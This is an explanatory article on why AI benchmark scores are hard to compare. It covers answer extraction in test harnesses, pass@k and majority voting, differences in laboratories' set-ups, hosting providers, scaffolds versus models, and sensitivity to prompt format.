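# Standardised evaluation of AI models: why benchmark scores are hard to compare and how human judgement came to be used

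## What a benchmark score is and how it is produced

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models. The result is usually a single number, most often the percentage of items a model got right. Developers publish these scores in launch announcements, and websites rank models by them on leaderboards. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes that chief executives also quote them to shareholders.

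Most of the models evaluated are language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next. Some are agents, which combine a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In both cases, the score depends on the model and the rest of the evaluation procedure.

### One question, from file to score

The best-known benchmark for language models is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. One question is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The four options are protein transporters called GLUT4, a route that works only when insulin is present, the enzyme hexokinase, and another family of transporters. The answer key gives the first, option A. The 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly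 available models, explains how MMLU questions like this one are used to produce a score.

The item starts out as a line of data. A test harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects the answers and scores them. It first puts the item into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout used for every item. A typical MMLU template opens with a sentence announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject, gives the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Answer:" so that a letter naturally comes next. Most evaluators also put five solved questions in front ("five-shot" prompting), which makes the model less likely to reply with something that is not one of the options.

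The evaluator then needs access to the model. An evaluator who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run it locally and read its internal probabilities. Evaluators usually reach commercial models through an online interface, and many of these interfaces return only text. The evaluator also chooses settings: how much randomness enters the choice of each word, how long the reply may be and, for models that reason before answering, how much computing they may use. Sometimes outsiders cannot repeat the run at all. Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the developers of PaLM 2 and GPT-4 tested internal versions that they never released.

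The harness has to turn the model's raw output into an answer. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The harness can pick whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability, or it can let the model write and then look for a letter in the text. These methods can produce different scores. In a made-up example from Hugging Face, the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", but it ranks the correct letter first among the four, so the first method awards a point and the second does not. It can also be hard to find the answer in a written reply. Claude 3 replied to Mai and Liang in complete sentences, so they had to add an instruction to give only a single letter.

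The harness then compares the extracted letter with the key and records a 1 or a 0. Keys contain mistakes too. Gema and colleagues reviewed 5,700 MMLU questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's items had an error of some kind.

The final step is to average the marks. With N items and a mark s for each, the plain score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N. An evaluator could instead score each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately and average those scores, which can give a different result because the subjects differ in size. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of 1,000 law questions and 90% of 100 algebra questions. It scores 62.7% when averaged by question and 75% when averaged by subject. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, regard the average over questions as correct for MMLU. They add that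 the choice shifts real results by several percentage points and that many reports do not mention it.

### Three kinds of test

Marking the glucose item is easy because only four answers are possible. Biderman and colleagues trace the popularity of this format to what they call the Key Problem. People can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by leaving no wording to interpret. Short-answer questions nearly avoid it, since a program can compare a number or a name with the correct answer. But multiple-choice questions are less realistic, because users seldom supply four options with one of them right, and guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%.

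Open-ended answers such as summaries, essays or advice need a grader. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. They are cheap and repeatable, but they give low scores to good answers that use unexpected words. Expert graders can recognise such answers, but they are too slow and expensive for large tests and have their own biases on complicated questions. Many evaluators now use an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. This reintroduces the Key Problem through the grader. On the public voting site Arena, visitors choose the better of two replies without a reference answer.

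The remaining kind is the agent task, in which the model works through many steps in a computer environment and the evaluator checks the outcome by running something. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the harness runs the program's tests afterwards and sees whether they pass, regardless of how the model describes its repair. The model needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and retries, so the score reflects the two together. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relays an argument that machine learning has advanced fastest where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as in competitive programming. If so, the supply of checkable tasks has affected what models are good at as well as what evaluators can measure.

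### One attempt or many

Evaluators usually allow some randomness in a model's output, so the model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. The standard measure is pass@1, the share of items solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. A model that solves an item in c of n runs scores c/n on that item.

A less strict measure, pass@k, counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n runs are right, and n is at least as large as k, evaluators estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n runs are all wrong. If a model solves an item 30% of the time, its expected pass@1 on that item is 30%, but its expected pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

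Outside an exam, nobody has an answer key for picking the right attempt out of ten. Best-of-n therefore uses a selector, such as a set of program tests or a second model, to choose which of the model's n attempts to submit. The score depends on the selector and cannot exceed pass@n. Majority voting needs no selector because the model submits the most common answer from its n attempts, but it works only where answers can match exactly, as letters and numbers do. Voting over many attempts will almost always produce the right answer if the model gives it 40% of the time and gives three wrong answers 20% of the time each. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, voting will almost always produce that wrong answer.

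When Google launched its Gemini Ultra model, for example, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU and compared it with GPT-4's reported 86.4%. GPT-4's score came from ordinary five-shot prompting, while Gemini Ultra's came from a method that samples many reasoned answers and takes the majority answer if the majority is large enough. Mai and Liang note that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% under ordinary five-shot prompting, so the choice of method determined which model scored higher.

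### How shared tests came to steer the field

For its first three decades, AI had few common measures of performance. The main American funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes an account in which DARPA managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. In 1985 a manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest instead. Teams would build speech recognisers, DARPA would test them on recordings that none of the teams had heard, and the most accurate would win the grant. His colleague Charles Wayne held the first contest in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively a year later with five more teams competing. Counting correctly transcribed words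 settled a dispute that years of argument had not, although it was a crude measure that ignored how much each word mattered to the sentence.

The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists its elements as public training data, a set of enrolled competitors and a referee who scores their entries. Accounts differ on how it relates to the "AI winter", the collapse in funding of those years. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the 1987 result helped bring on the winter. Koch and Peterson, and *Datasets*, a textbook chapter that Hardt co-wrote, say the winter came first and the contests followed as a remedy. This second order seems more likely, since DARPA was planning the contests by 1985.

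The next turning point was ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it was larger and was trained on graphics cards. Research on neural networks grew rapidly the following year.

Language researchers were among the first to adopt shared tests after the DARPA contests. In 2018 GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined several language tasks into one benchmark with a single overall score. Developers trained their models on examples of each task before testing them. Models soon saturated GLUE, meaning that the best scored too close to the maximum to tell apart, and a harder version, SuperGLUE, replaced it. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which tested models without first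 training them on each task and gave them at most a few examples in the prompt. Most models at the time scored close to the rate expected from guessing, and the best, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. By mid-2024 several models scored about 88%, close to the 89.8% that MMLU's creators had estimated for human experts, and developers have since largely moved on to harder tests.

Developers each ran MMLU in their own way, and several groups tried to impose some uniformity.

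- Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) put the same prompts and worked examples to nearly every model. In 2024 its MMLU results differed from the developers' own by up to five percentage points. Stanford CRFM, the centre behind it, has since published work covering models as recent as GPT-5.1, from late 2025.
- EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, built the lm-evaluation-harness, which runs almost any benchmark on almost any model and leaves the choice of benchmark to the user. It remains a standard tool, now one among many.
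- Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness on openly available models and ranked them in public from 2023. *Challenging Human-Level Models* describes its 2024 overhaul with harder tests, after which some models moved by as many as 59 places. Hugging Face retired it in 2025.

Hardt (2025) argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks should not have worked at all. Statistics textbooks tell researchers to lock away the test data until the very end, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested against it thousands of times, keeping whatever raised the score. Hardt accepts the criticisms that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and make models look too good in comparisons with people, and he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

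He explains their success by saying that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. The best evidence comes from Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original recipes as closely as they could. *Datasets* recounts that every model did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, but the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. A developer could therefore use the test to choose between two designs, even though its percentages meant little.

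It is less clear how far this extends. According to the same chapter, an older method, the support vector machine, kept pace with neural networks on handwritten digits in the 1990s, which helped to turn researchers away from neural networks, the approach that later won. Koch and Peterson see lasting harm in the opposite effect: once accuracy on a benchmark was what counted, the safest career move was to extend the current winner, and other approaches faded. The evidence for stable rankings also comes mainly from image classifiers that all learned from the same training data, whereas language models learn from whatever their developers collected. Hardt does not expect the old stability to hold for language models, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report contradictory rankings even among benchmarks meant to capture similar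 skills. They propose giving every model identical practice on a benchmark's task before the test, which compares what models could learn to do rather than how they perform as released.

### What a fair comparison needs

For two models' scores to be comparable, both models have to answer the same items. Scores with the same benchmark name can come from different items. Stanford, for example, has published two different "MMLU" scores for the same models, one from all 57 subjects and one from only five. The test conditions also have to match, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and the harness. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another.

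The test also needs enough items to distinguish a real gap between the models from luck. Biderman and colleagues give margins of error of about 2.8 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a fairly small set of science questions, and about 0.75 on the much larger MMLU. Published results often omit such margins, and only 22.8% of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined quantify uncertainty. The items should also be new to both models. Otherwise, the weaker model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test, which Hardt compares to a weaker student cramming better for an exam.

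Finally, the test has to measure the ability that people take it to measure, a property called construct validity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts current accuracy at about 99.87% on MNIST, a classic set of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students. That score doesn't show how well the same methods would read the dosage on a doctor's scrawled prescription, which would have to be tested on prescriptions.

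## Why the same benchmark gives different scores in different hands

The gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, became known in 2023, when users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the leaderboard's figure was much lower than the one Meta had published. To explain the gap, Hugging Face tested eight models with three programs that run MMLU: the code released by the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used.

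The three prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's, for instance, left out the opening line that names the subject. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The original code chose the most probable of the four letters, HELM read the letter that the model wrote, and EleutherAI's harness chose the most probable complete answer, made up of the letter and the text that follows it.

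The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token makes it smaller. If one option has three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, the first comes to 0.125 and the second to about 0.047. The shorter option scores higher, even though each token of the longer one was more likely. A harness can correct for length by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens, and whether it does so can change the benchmark score.

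| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Comparing complete answers lowered some scores but raised that of GPT-NeoX 20B, which had scored about as well as guessing, by seven points. It also put Falcon 40B ahead of both LLaMA models, which had beaten it under the other two programs. Adding a constant therefore couldn't convert one set of scores into the other. Volunteers later rewrote EleutherAI's harness to follow the original code, so even a score labelled with the harness's name depends on the version used.

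Using the same harness does not guarantee the same result either. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with Stanford's published records. On one benchmark, the two runs had no items in common because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows from which HELM picks its examples. On another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, all marked wrong, while the rerun produced real replies and a low but nonzero score.

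### What the laboratories run

In LLaMA's case, outsiders used different code. Developers also change their own procedures from one release to the next, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark measures how many of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects a model can fix, using the projects' own tests to check each fix. For about two years, developers regularly quoted their results when launching models.

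Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, dropped the planning tool and switched reasoning off. It seems to have kept that set-up up to Opus 4.5, whose score is an average over 5 runs. For Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Mythos and Opus 4.7 it returned to 5 runs, now at maximum reasoning effort. In the table of results published with Opus 4.6, only the scores of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from matching set-ups.

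OpenAI changed less. From o3-mini onwards it used a subset of 477 tasks, and for o3-mini it averaged 4 runs. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, attributes the 23 missing tasks to infrastructure problems in its 2025 post *Why benchmarking is hard*. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5, but for Gemini 3 it published a separate document describing an average over 10 runs through its public interface. The model had a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer, and Google seems to have used all 500 tasks.

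Of these differences, the number of runs matters least, because averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score steadier but does not push it up or down. The missing tasks can bias a score, though only within limits. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 66.8%, and if it would have solved them all, 71.4%. A few points can matter a great deal here, because Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that the top thirty entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard spanned only 8.8 points and that the top two were tied.

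Reasoning settings are harder to allow for, because more reasoning does not always raise accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran four models at lower and higher reasoning effort across several agent benchmarks. More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A reader who knows that only one of two scores used reasoning therefore cannot tell which score benefited from the difference.

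OpenAI made a more serious change to how it tested models on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. It took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the voting and added tools. Voting and tools both affect a model's expected score and how much that score varies between runs. OpenAI warned readers in a footnote not to directly compare results with and without tools, but it showed both in the same bar chart.

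By late 2026, some outside leaderboards were listing the set-up next to the score. Snorkel AI, a data company, lists the model, scaffold, effort level and software version for every run on a test of code quality. GPT-6 Astra has two entries with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. On the strictest measure, it scored 16.33% at the highest effort and 14.80% at medium effort. The listed version numbers show that the two runs also used different versions of Codex, so the gap may not come from effort alone.

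### The route to the model

Two evaluators with identical code and settings can still get different scores if they access the model in different ways. This is mostly a problem with open models, which many companies host and sell access to. Epoch AI tested this by running five open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changing only the company that hosted the model. Scores differed between providers for every model.

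The causes were mundane. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies. Others set a lower limit on reply length than they had advertised, which hurts models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA-Diamond, and several providers did not allow that many. Requests sent to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, lost their reasoning setting on the way, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

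In its experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong if it still failed. For the scores it publishes, it normally reruns requests until no errors remain, so the experiment shows larger gaps than a careful evaluator would report. But evaluators can only rerun the errors they notice, and a cut-off reply can look like an ordinary wrong answer. Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so the faults are most common just after a release, when people are most eager for scores.

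The programming interface can also affect scores, even for models that only one company hosts. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the older one that most providers imitate. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and that older standard on tau-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. MiniMax had an interest in steering customers to its own interface, and someone else should check a gap this large before anyone relies on it.

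The model itself may change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind an address without notice. Intermediaries could also serve copies at different numerical precisions under one name. Few published results would let a reader detect any of this. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 results, and 98% of the rows either omit the platform that served the model or mark it as unknown.

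### What a scaffold changes

For agents, the scaffold usually has a larger effect than the route. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, shows how much scaffolds differ. SWE-agent gives the model 35 tools, while Aider gives it none. The scaffold mini-swe-agent shows the model the full history of its work, while OpenHands condenses it. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps once, while SWE-agent lets it try something, look at the result and try again.

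CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research results from the accompanying code, shows how much the scaffold can matter. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project by Kapoor and colleagues, hosts the official results. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores for that model of 33.33% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold and 42.22% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark. HAL's page *Claude Code* lists a score of 77.78% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

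*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how, a week after HAL published the CORE-Agent result, the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that the same model did far better with a scaffold using Claude Code. HAL's staff spent three days checking his result. They also corrected some grading errors by hand, which raised the score further, and then declared the benchmark solved.

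The older Opus 4.1, by contrast, scored 42.22% with Claude Code, which Batzner and colleagues report was lower than its score with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.1 was therefore ahead of Opus 4.5 when both used CORE-Agent but about 35 points behind when both used Claude Code, so the choice of scaffold changed which model looked better.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines why accuracy on this benchmark varies between scaffolds, using three models that each ran in three scaffolds. When the published code fails to run, an agent can repair it or write a replacement. On the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents chose repair 82% of the time in the Codex scaffold and 49% in CORE-Agent. The scaffold changed how the models worked, and CORE-Agent's lower accuracy came largely from failures at this step.

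Other benchmarks show large differences too, though the quality of the evidence varies.

- On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on the standard scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take these figures from the leaderboard of a software vendor, Morph. (The "harness" in their title is what is called the scaffold here.)
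- On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.
- On a smaller version of that benchmark, HAL's results show GPT-5 falling from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini losing nearly 48 points, when HAL's general-purpose scaffold replaced SWE-agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote these figures. According to Kapoor and colleagues, SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 such comparisons.
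- On tau-bench, GPT-4o moved by 26.7 points in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) after a change to a single setting that selects the scaffold. The test had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so the whole difference amounts to four tasks.
- On MBABench 2.0, which asks for financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. With 101 tasks, that is a difference of about eight.

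The widest collection of cases comes from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where teams submit their own agents. Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%. But these teams worked at different times and with different budgets. Scores also varied under a single name. The company EPAM submitted an agent three times under one name with this same model, and it solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Some of the apparent difference between scaffolds may therefore come from differences between versions, or in how many attempts a team allowed.

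### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

A list of large swings cannot show how much scaffolds matter in general, because people write down the swings that surprise them. A better method is to run several models in several scaffolds and divide up the variation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H and split its variance into three parts:

Var(B) = Var over models of the average across scaffolds + Var over scaffolds of the average across models + interaction

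The first part is large if some models do better than others on average. The second is large if some scaffolds do. The interaction is what remains, and it is large if a scaffold helps some models more than others. An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows how it works:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
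| Average | 55 | 67 | 61 |

The models' averages lie 1 point either side of 61, so the model part is 1² = 1. The scaffolds' averages lie 6 points either side, so the scaffold part is 6² = 36. If there were no interaction, model A in scaffold X would score 61 + 1 − 6 = 56. It scores 60, 4 points more, and each of the other cells is also 4 points from its expected value, so the interaction part is 4² = 16. The total is 53, of which the model accounts for 2%, the scaffold for 68% and the interaction for 30%.

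The interaction between model and scaffold can reverse a ranking. If scaffold Y added 12 points to every model, A would stay ahead of B in both columns. In the table, however, A leads by 10 points in X and B leads by 6 in Y. A leaderboard that used only X would show A as clearly better, and readers couldn't tell from its results that the ranking reverses in Y.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim that when leading models of similar strength do tasks that take many steps, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold kept the entire history and never retried a failed tool. The improved one condensed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failures. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state if the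 agent got stuck.

Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved them by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times that across models, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. In the logs, agents in the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The improved scaffold reduced these failures without adding any knowledge to the model.

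The experiment shows that the choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the choice of model. It is poor evidence that this is usually the case, because the three models already had almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, while the three scaffolds ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate, which made the result likely. The six reversals are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since three of them involve a gap of half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts.

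Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, ran an experiment with the same design and got a different result. They had agents speed up 65 slow software systems, using three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) in three existing scaffolds (OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code). GLM beat DeepSeek by 12.7 points on average. No two scaffolds differed by more than 3.3 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. There was some sign that the best scaffold depends on the model, since Qwen did best in Claude Code and the other two models did best in OpenHands.

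*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified together, using a method from educational testing that estimates each agent's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each task. Over all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects cannot be separated from the scaffold's. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose leaderboard has far more overlap, the model's share was 88% and the scaffold's was 8%.

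Applying the formula above to the published averages of the two experiments puts all four results side by side:

| Source | What was compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 near-equal models, 3 scaffolds built to differ | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 existing scaffolds | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 10 models, 10 scaffolds, public entries | 81% | 14% | 5% |
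| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 models, 45 scaffolds, public entries | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The shares are imprecise. Bulut's interval for the scaffold's share on SWE-bench Verified runs from 2% to 39%, and in every row the interaction includes some chance variation between runs. Still, the first row differs clearly from the others, probably because of which models were compared. A share of variance depends on the set of models and scaffolds in the comparison. Public leaderboards include both weak and strong models, so differences between models account for most of the variance in scores. If three models are chosen because they are equally strong, the choice of model explains little of the variance.

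Bulut's results therefore do not refute the claim about near-equal models, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues had said that smaller scaffold variance across benchmarks would be "in tension" with it. The results do rule out the broader reading, that scores on agent leaderboards mostly reflect scaffolds. They also suggest that reversals are less common than six in nine. Where two models had both run in the same two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that their order changed between scaffolds in 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps.

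METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's plain scaffolds understated what models could do with commercial products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those scaffolds with such products. METR had already tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, and GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the one it rates highest.

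Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. This fits METR's explanation that these products are built for people who check in on the work.

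METR's comparison covers two models, and a difference that is not significant could still be real. METR also describes its adaptations of the products as rough. Even so, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code showed no significant gain over a simple loop on METR's tasks, but scored 36 points higher than it did with CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench. One explanation that fits most of the evidence is that a bad or badly matched scaffold can lower a model's score a lot, while the choice between competent scaffolds matters much less. The 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro fits less well, unless the standard scaffold there was a poor match for that model.

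### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

An evaluator comparing models therefore has to choose between giving them all the same scaffold and giving each the one that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Much of the disagreement about scaffolds comes from using one score for both purposes.

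A shared scaffold removes one source of unfairness, since no developer can gain by spending more on engineering. The resulting ranking also seems to hold reasonably well in other scaffolds. Bulut estimated the strength of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from their runs in other scaffolds, and found a correlation of 0.95 with their results in the benchmark's reference scaffold, Terminus 2. This suggests that the ranking is reliable for models that are far apart, but it is weaker evidence for the order of neighbours at the top of a table, where a small change is enough to swap two places.

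A shared scaffold is not neutral either. Kapoor and colleagues tested models with two scaffolds for using websites and found that Claude models did better with one, BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models with the other, SeeAct. The choice of a standard scaffold for such a benchmark therefore helps determine which company's models score highest. Any fault in a shared scaffold also affects every score. A scaffold supplied with tau-bench contained examples from the test itself, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they had to discard.

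Using the best scaffold for each model avoids these problems and is closer to what customers buy. It is also the right way to test whether a model can do something at all, since a low score in a poor scaffold shows very little. Anyone relying on the CORE-Agent result in late 2025 would have thought that Opus 4.5 failed most of CORE-Bench, days before HAL declared the benchmark solved. But the "best" scaffold is only the best that someone has found so far. Developers know their own models and can spend months adjusting a scaffold, while an outsider may have only a week. If a scaffold is tuned to get the highest score on one benchmark, the model also may not do as well on other tasks.

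Both kinds of number are useful, and testing a small grid of models and scaffolds gives both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a minimum of two models in two scaffolds, with everything else held constant. Their own grid of nine combinations, at two runs of 100 tasks each, cost about $216. Other benchmarks can cost much more. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. For leaderboards, Bulut suggests a cheaper approach, running every new model in one reference scaffold and every new scaffold with a few strong models.

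Statistical methods can estimate scores for untested combinations of model and scaffold, but only roughly. Bulut's predictions of SWE-bench Verified scores for such combinations were off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's scores in other scaffolds did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points. Both errors are nearly as large as the 8.8-point gap between first and thirtieth place, so a buyer choosing among the leading models still has to test them in the scaffold the buyer will use.

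## How prompt wording and answer extraction change a score

Two evaluators who use the same model and settings can get different scores if they word or lay out the prompt differently. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had the small model Llama 2 7B sort short passages into four types of stereotype. The model got 4.3% right when the template labelled its parts "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% right without the two colons. Guessing among four labels would give 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

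### Why the same question can get a different answer

A language model calculates the probability of the next token from the exact tokens before it. A colon, an extra space or a capital letter changes those tokens and shifts the probabilities a little, even if a person would not notice. This rarely matters when the model gives the right option a probability of 0.95, but it can change which option ranks higher when one has a probability of 0.41 and another 0.39.

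In multiple-choice tests, models also tend to favour particular positions or letters. A model that favours B when unsure scores higher on a test where B is often right, and lower if someone shuffles the options. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found this bias in all eleven models they tested. Every model's accuracy fell when they replaced the letters A to D with other symbols, such as a dollar sign or an ampersand.

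The position of the instruction can also change a score. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) had five small open models sort news stories by topic and sentences from film reviews by sentiment in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. Some templates kept the instruction next to the text, while another put the instruction and the list of labels first, then the text, then a request for the answer. Every model scored 6 to 47 percentage points lower on both tasks with that last template. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved scores by at most 6.3 points in either direction. One possible reason, which Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test, is that a model could read a lone sentence as something to classify or something to continue, whereas a longer question makes its purpose clear.

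### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, the highest score minus the lowest over a set of equivalent templates. If m(p) is a model's score with template p, then

spread = max m(p) − min m(p)

A model that scores 71%, 74% and 78% with three prompt templates has a spread of 7 points. Adding a template can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread based on three templates is not comparable with one based on 300. Part of any spread is also due to chance, because noisy scores will differ even if the templates have no effect.

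Sclar and colleagues introduced this measure. Their rules generate prompt formats by varying separators, spaces, capitals and the numbering of options without changing the words. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. Spreads remained large in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. Across 320 formats, Llama 2 70B had a spread of at least 29 points on a quarter of the tasks with one worked example, and at least 31 points with five.

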